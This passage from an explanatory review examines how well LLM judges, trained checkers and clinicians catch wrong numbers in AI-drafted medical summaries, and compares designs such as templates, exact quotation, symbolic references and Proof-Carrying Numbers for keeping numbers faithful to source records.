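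A comparison that gives too little weight to context can also miss a number attached to the wrong item. The Quantity Hallucination Index records the phrase or name nearest to each number, but uses it only to choose between several matching numbers. A number that appears once in the source will therefore match wherever the summary puts it. If only one drug in a medication list has a 20 mg dose, the index would accept a summary that gives that dose for a different drug.

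A program also can't tell whether it has the right source. Kwon and colleagues' annotators checked 8,042 items in 105 notes, including numbers, symptoms and treatments, and found that the tables did not support 2,195 of them (27%). The share was 42% in discharge summaries. A summary that copied such a note perfectly would match the note but not the tables. The program can report the disagreement, but someone still has to find out which figure is right.

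## How many wrong numbers do AI judges and human reviewers catch?

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether another model's text is correct or supported. Both LLM judges and reviewing clinicians miss errors. The clearest figures for numbers come from fact-checking, where GPT-5.4 Pro rejected about 90% of claims in which researchers had replaced a number at random, but also 22% of correct claims. The results below for clinicians reviewing AI drafts cover some kinds of error separately, such as omissions, but not wrong numbers. In one study, doctors caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

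### Planting errors to test a checker

The standard test of a checker is error injection, in which researchers plant a known error in a correct text and see whether the checker finds it. Natural errors are harder to use because nobody knows how many there are. If a checker finds 30 wrong doses in a set of real notes, the notes may contain 40 in total, or 300. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label.

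Error injection needs a correct text to start from, and such texts are hard to find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their census of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, and the two collections averaged about 7 and 11 differences per note. The researchers had to correct the notes before planting errors in them.

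Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. A program that replaces doses at random may produce one that no pharmacy stocks, such as 437 mg. It may also change a dose in one sentence but not in the next, so a checker can spot the contradiction without looking at the source. But planted errors can also be harder to find if researchers use a model to generate the most plausible wrong dose.

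BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, compared how well detectors catch artificial and natural errors. They created the artificial errors by removing facts from conversations between patients and clinicians, which led to summaries with content that the conversations did not support. They also collected natural errors, which models had made unprompted when summarizing consultations. A detector's results on the artificial errors did not reliably predict its results on the natural ones. The exceptions were detectors that the researchers had built from language models and developed on the artificial errors, which also worked well on the natural ones.

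Qiu and colleagues found closer agreement between results on planted and natural errors in general texts. They tested 14 models on passages with planted errors and on 400 passages from collections of natural errors. The models that were more accurate on the first set were usually more accurate on the second, with a correlation of 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. These correlations show only that the models rank similarly on both sets. The ranking would be the same if every model caught natural errors half as often as planted ones. Planted errors are therefore more useful for choosing between checkers than for estimating how many wrong doses a checker would catch in a clinic.

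### Wrong doses that leave the score unchanged

Many LLM judges grade with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, physicians wrote about 11 criteria per question. Farrow and colleagues tested whether a planted error lowers the score.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers. Two other models identified which types of error could apply to each answer. For example, a dosage error requires an answer that mentions a drug. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then planted a single error. A program checked that the rest of the answer had barely changed; a dosage error could remove and add at most six tokens each. Another model checked that the error was present, could affect care and read naturally. A grading model then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric.

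Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) rated a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In all 36 ratings of dosage and threshold errors, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Across all 13 types of error, the share was 80.3%. The researchers had highlighted the changed words, so these ratings don't measure whether clinicians would have found the errors themselves.

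The grading models mostly gave the two versions the same score:

| Test | Planted error | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Dosage | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| HealthBench | Threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |
| LiveMedBench | Dosage | 8.9% | 84.6% | 6.5% |
| LiveMedBench | Threshold | 11.5% | 80.3% | 8.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | Dosage | 3.6% | 92.7% | 3.6% |
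| HealthBench Professional | Threshold | 5.8% | 90.9% | 3.4% |

Even the 19.9% overstates how often the grader caught a wrong dose. The score rose in 11.6% of the same pairs, and a wrong dose shouldn't raise a score, so some of the changes in both directions must be noise. On HealthBench Professional, a dosage error was exactly as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

Rubrics caught other errors more often. Recommending the wrong treatment lowered the HealthBench score in 60.5% of pairs. The difference arises because people write the criteria before they see the answer. They can predict that a good answer will recommend paracetamol and may write a criterion for it, but an answer that recommends 50 g meets that criterion as well as one that recommends 500 mg. In a related experiment, Farrow and colleagues removed all criteria that named a specific fact. On the hardest errors, the share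 of pairs with equal scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

The graders were checking answers to health questions rather than summaries, so they had no medical record containing the correct dose. The result still matters for developers who grade summaries with a fixed rubric, because a summary can meet a criterion such as "lists the current medication" even if a dose is wrong by a factor of ten.

Farrow and colleagues also tried a checker that split each answer into separate claims, searched for evidence on each one, and flagged those it could not support. They ran it on 380 pairs in which the rubric score had not changed. The checker picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it in 87.5% of those, or about 78% of all pairs. Dosage errors were among the types it detected best. However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established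 how many of those claims were wrong.

### Which changes to a number mislead a model

Fact-checking is closer to checking a summary, because the model receives both a statement and the evidence for it. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took real claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, altered their numbers in six ways, and had models decide from the evidence whether each claim was true. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) repeated the test with newer models and trained a small one, Qwen3-8B, on altered claims.

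The first six rows below give the share of altered claims that each model correctly rejected in the 2026 test. The last row gives the share of unaltered true claims that each model correctly accepted.

| Change to a true claim | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | 25% becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" | 93.4% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| Wrong approximation | $1,025 becomes "about 1200 dollars" | 92.7% | 85.1% | 95.7% |
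| Random number of the same length | 100,000 becomes 423,823 | 90.1% | 87.0% | 99.5% |
| Wrong number in words | 3.5% becomes "six percent" | 86.1% | 69.6% | 96.3% |
| Minus sign added | 4% becomes −4% | 39.2% | 27.3% | 98.1% |
| Number hidden | 100,000 becomes ####### | 17.0% | 8.9% | 100% |
| No change | | 78.1% | 86.4% | 93.2% |

The models did worst on hidden numbers. In the 2025 test, they often treated the symbols as placeholders and accepted the claim. A summary is unlikely to contain this error, so the low score matters less than it appears to. Errors with the minus sign are more realistic, because a summary can turn a fall into a rise, as with the loss in brackets that became a profit. But the minus-sign result is based on only 52 claims.

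The random numbers and the numbers written as words are the errors most like a changed dose. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted about 10% of the random numbers and 14% of the numbers written as words, even though it was given the correct figure. Writing the number as a word probably makes the check harder because the model can't compare digits.

A checker must also accept legitimate changes to a number, such as correct rounding, and some models do this poorly. In the 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 82.7% of unaltered true claims. It accepted 60.7% when Aarnes and Setty rounded the number correctly and added "about", and 43.9% when they replaced the number with a range that contained it. A hospital that used this model to check summaries would get many false alerts about correctly rounded numbers.

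Prompts can help models detect more wrong numbers, but they often also make models accept fewer correct claims. When given one example of each kind of alteration, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode rejected 88.2% of the claims with an added minus sign, up from 58.8%. But it accepted 63.1% of unaltered true claims, down from 71.5%.

### Training a checker on altered numbers

Training worked much better than prompting. Across all six changes, the trained Qwen3-8B rejected 97.7% of altered claims, compared with 62.8% before training and 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. It also accepted more of the unaltered true claims than the untrained model or GPT-5.4 Pro did.

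The model learned to catch wrong numbers from the altered examples. When Aarnes and Setty trained the same model only on original claims, it accepted 95.8% of the true ones but rejected only 8.7% of those with altered numbers. It had probably learned what a true claim usually looks like, since its training included no examples of a claim made false by changing one number.

A trained checker can still be weak on kinds of errors that were left out of its training. A version trained without examples of hidden numbers rejected only 13.4% of them, and a version trained without examples of numbers changed into words rejected 62.0% of those. Leaving out other kinds of errors mattered less. For example, a version trained without random numbers still rejected 94.0% of them.

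The researchers measured the 97.7% on test claims they had altered in the same ways as the training claims. On a second collection of English fact-checks, the trained model gave a usable answer far more often than the untrained model, but its accuracy was not significantly different. On Spanish claims, accuracy rose only from 96.4% to 97.5%. A clinical checker would need examples of the errors that scribes make, including a correct number beside the wrong drug, an error that none of the six changes covers.

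### Noticing an error without finding it

A checker may correctly mark a paragraph as wrong but point to the wrong part of it. Qiu and colleagues measured how well models detect errors and how well they locate them separately. They altered encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions by planting three kinds of errors: a wrong name or relation, a changed number or date, and an invented detail. Models then had to decide whether each text contained an error, identify the wrong words and correct them.

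The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly judged whether an English text contained an error 84.9% of the time, and it scored 73.0 out of 100 for locating the incorrect words. GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% and 42.9 on the same two tasks. Even when GPT-5.4 located the incorrect words, it corrected them properly only 63.8% of the time.

The paper groups its results by how subtle the errors were, not by whether they involved a number. The average detection rate across the models was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. Subtle errors were surprisingly easier to detect than moderate ones, possibly because a text could contain several of them. The published example of a subtle case, about a popular song, has six changes, including a year that is off by one and a chart run of 28 weeks instead of 29. A model that noticed any one of the six would have classified the text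 correctly.

The models worked from memory, without a source document, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would check a dose against a record. But a similar gap between detecting an error and locating it would matter there too, because a doctor who is alerted only that a medication list contains an error has to check every dose in it.

### Judges that miss omitted facts

When a note omits a dose, the judge has no number to compare with the source. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues planted 293 omissions and a total of 202 additions and alterations in clinical notes, then tested eight judge prompts with one of OpenAI's GPT models. The prompts differed in whether they asked about missing information, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it judged the note once or eight times.

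The researchers first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its correct version, where 0.5 is chance. The eight prompts had rates between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

In a clinic, there is no correct version of a note to compare with, so the judge has to assess the note on its own. The prompt with the best scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The same prompt did better on wrong statements. It was also tested on 300 clinical texts from another collection, half of which contained one error labelled by physicians. When set to flag 10% of the correct texts, it detected 51.3% of the errors.

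Rewording the prompt or repeating the question made little difference. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether each one was in the note. A version that did this in several steps detected 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another version, which did everything in a single request, detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. For a medication list, the model would list every dose the doctor mentioned and look for each one in the note.

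Both versions still missed most omissions. They did especially badly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, such as a dose that had disappeared from the medication list but remained in the plan. The study also supports the caution about planted errors, because none of the cut-offs that Fox and colleagues had set on planted omissions carried over to 261 real notes from the scribe census.

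### Why most alerts can be false

A checker can detect nearly every wrong number and still raise mostly false alerts, because correct numbers are so much more common. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 numbers are wrong, and that a check detects 90% of wrong numbers and falsely flags 5% of correct ones:

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
- Total: 58.5, or about 59 alerts

Only 9 of the 59 alerts, about 15%, point to a real error, and the check misses one wrong number. In general, if *p* is the share of numbers that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

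pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table gives this share for a check that detects 90% of wrong numbers.

| Wrong numbers per 1,000 | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | 67% | 91% | 99% |

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real far more than improving detection does. If the check in the example found all ten errors, that share would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would instead raise it to 48%. In the table, alerts also become less trustworthy as summaries improve, because a more accurate summarizer makes fewer errors while the check raises about as many false alarms.

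The fact-checking results and the formula give a rough estimate of how many alerts current models would raise. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 90.1% of random numbers and 21.9% of correct claims. With 10 wrong numbers in 1,000, it would raise about 226 alerts, 9 of them real. The trained Qwen3-8B would raise about 77, 10 of them real. News claims are often harder to verify than a dose in a medication list, so a checker for summaries could have a much lower false-alarm rate. A rule-based comparison should raise very few false alarms on quantities it can parse and pair correctly.

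Someone who checks only the 59 flagged numbers, instead of all 1,000, could find nine of the ten errors. But with ten numbers per note, a doctor would see an alert on roughly every second note, and five out of six alerts would be false. The doctor might start to dismiss alerts without looking, but none of these studies tested that.

### What reviewing clinicians catch

Hospitals usually rely on the clinician who signs the note to find its errors. The only detection rate from planted errors comes from a study by Biro and colleagues, summarized by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. Unlike the AI judges, physicians therefore don't seem to be especially bad at catching omissions, but they missed most errors of both kinds.

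In the census, at most 6.5% of scribe notes contained a verified wrong dose or measurement. If doctors caught a quarter to a third of those errors, at most 4% to 5% of signed notes would still contain one. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different tasks, and doctors who remember the consultation may catch more.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint on medRxiv, reports a trial of naturally occurring errors in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from a template or drafted by a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

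Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). The counts are small, but the difference is large. A clinician who has just seen the patient will notice a symptom that nobody mentioned, but a wrong expansion is harder to spot because it appears where the correct term belongs.

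Yesil gives no separate figures for doses or measurements. A plausible wrong dose seems to me more like a wrongly expanded abbreviation than an invented symptom, because the drug is right and the sentence looks normal. Some abbreviations also give dosing information. In British prescriptions "OD" means once daily, but in eye clinics it can mean the right eye.

Clinicians in this trial changed 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place, so the number of edits is poor evidence of safety. To find out what reviewers miss, a hospital has to compare both the draft and the signed version with the record.

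Editing can also remove correct information. In a Korean study reported by JUCM, the Journal of Urgent Care Medicine, six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases. Raters scored the unedited AI drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the versions physicians had edited 4.23, and the notes physicians wrote by hand 4.03. They also rated the edited notes more correct than the handwritten ones (4.38 against 4.20). These averages don't show whether the edits removed any doses.

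### How much harm the errors could do

The best evidence on harm from summaries in routine use comes from a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care that covered 384 discharges. Each night, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a summary of each patient's hospital stay, refined it, checked it for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. Doctors could edit or ignore the draft, and used some of its text in 57% of discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

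Doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 of the summaries. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm or death. The most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and invented content (2%). The published categories do not separate wrong doses or laboratory values from other factual mistakes.

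Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe. The doctors rated the drafts before any editing, according to the researchers' conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, so the ratings support that description more strongly than they might seem to. A doctor who corrected the one dangerous draft would have prevented the harm.

But doctors can only rate errors they notice. If a doctor missed a plausible but wrong dose, it would have been counted as having no potential for harm. Most summaries received no detailed feedback, and those that did may not be typical. Even if they were typical, one case in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

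In the emergency trial, reviewers found no discrepancies with serious consequences in the 117 final records. Among the 58 records with AI drafts, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. Neither study was large enough to rule out rare but dangerous dose errors.

The low ratings in the Stanford pilot are compatible with Farrow and colleagues' study, in which clinical reviewers thought every dosage error they saw could change a patient's care. Those reviewers assessed answers that all contained an error, while the Stanford doctors assessed ordinary drafts, many of which may have had no wrong number. If one summary in 200 contained a dangerous dose, the average rating would hardly change, and a sample of 100 would contain no such summary about 61% of the time (0.995^100).

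## Can a system be built that does not misquote numbers?

A system can guarantee that every number it marks as verified matches a stored record, but not that the number is paired with the right drug, patient or date. The model selects which quantity to mention, and ordinary software either copies the value from the record or checks the model's digits against it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model reproducing the digits correctly.

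Suppose a record lists ramipril 2.5 mg once daily. The table shows four ways to get the dose into a summary.

| Method | What the model writes | What the software does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | A sentence with a blank for the dose, or nothing if a person wrote the template | Fills the blank with 2.5 mg | The model writes a number outside the blanks |
| Exact quotation | The number of a line in the record | Prints that line | The line is irrelevant or out of date |
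| Symbolic reference | A sentence containing a field name, such as "ramipril.dose" | Replaces the name with 2.5 mg | The model picks the wrong field or wrong surrounding words |
| Tagged number | "2.5" with the identifier of an entry in the record | Compares 2.5 with the entry | The model picks the wrong entry or leaves out the tag |

### Templates and exact quotations

Templates can rule out invented numbers, but people have to write them by hand for each kind of document, and the text can sound robotic. A model can write more varied templates. Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, had Gemini 3.7 Flash write fictional German discharge letters with placeholders for personal details, which a program then filled in. Of 1,150 letters, 40 (3.5%) had invalid or broken placeholders. In another 75, a checking model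 found personal details that Gemini had written as ordinary text instead of placeholders, including 47 ages. Most of these invented ages were in letters for which Gemini had received no age placeholder. A model could invent a dose in the same way if the record didn't include one.

If a system only quotes its source exactly, the model writes neither the words nor the numbers in the answer. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) gave models hospital guidelines with numbered lines. The models returned only line numbers, and software printed those lines. Three clinicians reviewed answers to 96 questions about acute care from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Four answers were irrelevant. None had a major omission, but 28 included unnecessary material. The answers averaged 109 words, compared with 39 for the reference answers.

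The researchers also tried a prompt that asked the model to copy the smallest safe set of sentences. Answers shrank to about 45 words, but 16 of the 96 now had a major omission. An answer that quotes a starting dose correctly but leaves out the maximum gives a clinician incomplete instructions. The line-number method was also less practical for long documents. On national guidelines of about 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini's answers averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28.

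Software that quotes text exactly will also copy any errors in it, such as a decimal point lost or a table row separated from its header when a file is converted. Ive and colleagues converted their guidelines from PDF files and cleaned the results by hand.

Some systems let the model add commentary. In *Deterministic Quoting*, a method from the medical device design company Invetech, the model cites passages by reference, and software replaces its version of each quotation with the original. This prevents the invented source text that Ye and Lin saw in their datasheet system. In Invetech's own test of 60 questions on private data, invented content outside the quotations fell from 12% with an ordinary RAG system to 2%. The remaining 2% matters because a busy reader may read the commentary and skip the quotation.

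*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) combines the two methods. A model drafted a template for each answer, and software filled it with exact sentences from the patient's notes. Exact sentences alone don't make a good answer, and the system scored only 42% in a competition on answering questions from such notes, although it ranked in the top ten on the main measures.

### Symbolic references

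*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method that gives the model more freedom. The model receives data in named fields and writes ordinary prose with field names in place of values. A program then replaces the field names with the values. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of a basketball team's points in the first two quarters, and leave the arithmetic to the program.

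In 20 basketball summaries, GPT-3.5 chose the right field for 99.8% of its references and GPT-4 for 99.5%. The researchers also tried adding links afterwards by searching the finished text for values that appeared in the data, but only 35% and 46% of those links were right. Many fields in a table of small numbers have the same value, so the digits alone don't show which field the model meant. A hospital record has the same problem when several drugs have a 20 mg dose.

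Sixty people checked summaries, some of which contained a planted wrong number. When they could hover over a number to see its source, they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no more likely to notice an error. A hospital should therefore not assume that source links will help doctors catch more wrong doses.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

The World Bank proposal by Solatorio, Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN), dates from September 2025. It lets the model write the digits but checks them before display:

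1. A database returns a set of structured claims. Each has an identifier, an indicator, an entity, a time, a value, a unit and metadata such as the dataset version.
2. The model writes its answer and encloses each number in a tag with a claim's identifier.
3. A verifier looks up the claim and compares the two values under a stated policy.
4. The screen shows the result. A verified number has a mark and details of its source, a flagged number has a warning because it failed the check, and a bare number has no mark because the model did not tag it.

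The display software decides which numbers get the mark, so a model can't earn one by typing a tick or the word "verified".

There are four matching policies. The examples use a claim that the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024, except the one for the alias policy, which concerns large numbers.

| Policy | When a number passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The values are equal | "5.7%" passes and "6%" fails |
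| Rounded | The values are equal after rounding to a set number of decimals | "6%" passes if the policy rounds to whole numbers |
| Alias | The values are equal after multiplication by a permitted scale | "5.7 thousand" passes for 5,700 |
| Tolerance with qualifier | The value is within a set margin and the text includes a word such as "about" | With a 10% margin, "about 6%" passes and "6%" fails |

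The exact policy can be too strict for statistics. In the paper's demonstration, the database stored the growth rate as 5.69201612823412. The model wrote 5.69%, and the exact policy produced a warning. Rounding to two decimals would have avoided the warning. Exact matching is more practical for prescribed doses, which don't have such long decimals.

The rounded policy has the opposite weakness. It rounds both values, so it can accept a wrong number. If the stored value is 5.7%, a model under a whole-number policy could write "6.4%" and pass, since both round to 6. A safer rule would round only the stored value and require the model to write the result, so "6%" would pass and "6.4%" would fail.

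### What the verified mark guarantees

PCN's soundness theorem states that if a number has the verified mark, at least one claim in the set matches it under the chosen policy. The proof is short because the verifier adds the mark only after it finds a match. Under an exact policy, a model can't change 5.7 to 5.9 and keep the mark.

The theorem covers only the number, not the rest of the sentence. A claim includes the entity and the time, but the matching rules compare only values. Suppose the model writes "Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7% in 2024" and tags the number with the Philippine claim. The number passes because the values are equal, even though the claim is about a different country.

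The same can happen with drugs. If a patient takes amlodipine 5 mg and ramipril 10 mg, a model could write "amlodipine 10 mg once daily" and tag the 10 with ramipril's claim. Doctors prescribe both drugs at 10 mg, so the sentence looks normal, and the mark could make a reader less likely to question it. The tag is an advantage over plain text only if the reader opens the source details, which would show ramipril's name.

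Units are another weak point. The formal rules convert the model's number to the claim's unit before comparing the two. But in the paper's sample code, the tag encloses only the digits and the stored claim has no unit, so the code would accept "125 mg" for a dose of 125 micrograms.

A clinical system could reduce both risks by inserting the whole phrase "ramipril 10 mg once daily" from a single entry. The drug, dose, unit and frequency would then stay together, although the model could still put the phrase under "medications stopped".

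### Correct numbers in the wrong place

Current models make this kind of mistake more often than they miscopy digits, at least in finance. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three AI agents 540 questions about American company filings. The researchers scored separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right company, concept, period, unit and scope.

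| Share of scored numbers | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and arithmetic matched the source | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Matched, but with the wrong meaning | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| The same error in financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| The same error in shareholding reports | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra reported that a group of investment firms held 256 shares in a company. The filing contained that number, but it was one firm's holding, and the group held 2,854,645.

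The second row also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which PCN would not verify because it covers only single values. The agents could retrieve only a limited number of passages, so some errors reflect missing evidence. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample also found somewhat more errors of meaning than the automatic scoring had. Still, the large difference between statements and shareholding reports suggests that the risk depends heavily on how much a reader must know to interpret a number.

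Papers written by AI research agents have the same problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes 53 unsupported numbers. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run, such as the baseline model's score reported as the new method's. Only 6 were absent from the agents' files.

### Numbers without tags

PCN can verify a number only if the model tags it. Suppose a model tags 90% of numbers and each note contains ten. If the omissions are independent, about 65% of notes (1 − 0.9^10) would contain at least one untagged number. Most untagged numbers would probably be correct, so readers might learn to ignore a missing verification mark.

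Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged numbers with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures, and does not measure how many errors the method prevents or how readers respond to the marks. The World Bank has since published software for PCN, including a ready-made connection to its Data360 statistics, but the project's website reports no evaluation either.

Results from a different system give some idea of how many errors such a check could catch. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes software that writes reports from databases and cites the query behind its numbers, but does not force the numbers to match the query results. One of its developers checked 50 numbers and found that 43 matched the cited table, 5 did not and 2 were unclear. None of the queries had retrieved substantively wrong evidence. An enforced comparison could have flagged the five mismatches if the model had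 tagged those numbers.

A stricter system can withhold an answer that fails its checks. The system in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) allows one repair and gives no answer if the repaired version also fails. A proof in the paper guarantees that every answer the system gives follows the rules its developers encoded, but an answer can follow those rules and still be wrong. The evaluation plan therefore measures wrong answers. It also measures coverage, the share of questions that receive an answer, because a system could otherwise look safe by answering almost nothing.

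### Why databases are easier than speech and notes

A laboratory feed stores the test, value, unit, patient and time in separate fields, so software can turn each result into a claim without a language model. A consultation or a free-text letter has no such fields, so a model must first extract the claims, which the verifier then treats as the source. If the software transcribes a dose incorrectly, the wrong dose becomes the claim, and a note that repeats it will receive the verified mark.

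In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a small open-weight model extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis and got 92.7% of numeric fields right. Most of the errors were omissions or formatting problems, such as failing to split a measurement into its dimensions. A missing claim is less dangerous than a wrong one, because it would leave the number in the summary unmarked or flagged, while a wrong claim can give the mark to a wrong number.

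Extraction can also corrupt a unit. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which collects measurements from materials science papers, found that its first system had changed unit labels without changing the numbers. This unit drift is in the reference data, so a later check against those data would approve the wrong amount and flag a summary that had copied the paper correctly.

Hospitals could verify only the values that already exist as structured data, such as prescriptions and laboratory results. But Kwon and colleagues found that doctors' notes contain much that the structured data lacks, and the most important number in a scribe's note may be a new dose that nobody has entered yet. Software can compare the note with the prescription once the doctor enters it.

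Structured input may also prevent many errors without any special display. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports on 135 letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The prompts supplied all the clinical data, and no letter contained a dose or clinical value that was absent from the input. A sample of this size can't rule out such errors in about 2% of letters, and a real record is far longer and messier than these prompts.

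### Measured effects in clinical software

Clinical studies of source-linked summaries have measured time and general accuracy more often than the accuracy of doses. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested summaries for patients with heart failure. A model extracted specified facts from earlier notes, then wrote a summary that ended with references to those notes. Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about eight patients, with the summary available for half of the patients.

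| | Record and summary | Record only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes |
| Correct answers | 86.7% | 88.1% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians who had the summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions, but for only 51.7% of those about doses of diuretics such as furosemide. They may have trusted the summary less for doses, or found the information incomplete. They valued the references but disliked scrolling to the end to find them, and some asked for sources that appear when the reader hovers over the text.

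The study did not count dose errors, and its references did not block unsupported numbers. The Stanford system described earlier also linked statements to their source notes, but doctors rated the safety of whole drafts, so their ratings don't show whether the links made the drafts safer.

Some hospital systems use another model instead of fixed rules to check whether source documents support a summary. At the Mayo Clinic, according to VentureBeat, one model splits each summary into individual facts and matches them to source documents, and a second model scores how well they agree. This can cover free text that a database check can't, but the second model can make the errors typical of LLM judges. In a test of the statement-by-statement check from *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs*, two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries consistent with the records. That figure alone does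 not measure how many errors the check prevented.

Evidence on reviewing time is also limited. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, notes that few studies measure how much work it takes to edit a draft. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per note. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that 17 clinicians spent 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit reviewing records after they received a summary tool, down from 3 minutes 22 seconds. The study did not measure source links separately, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes for the 18-second decrease.
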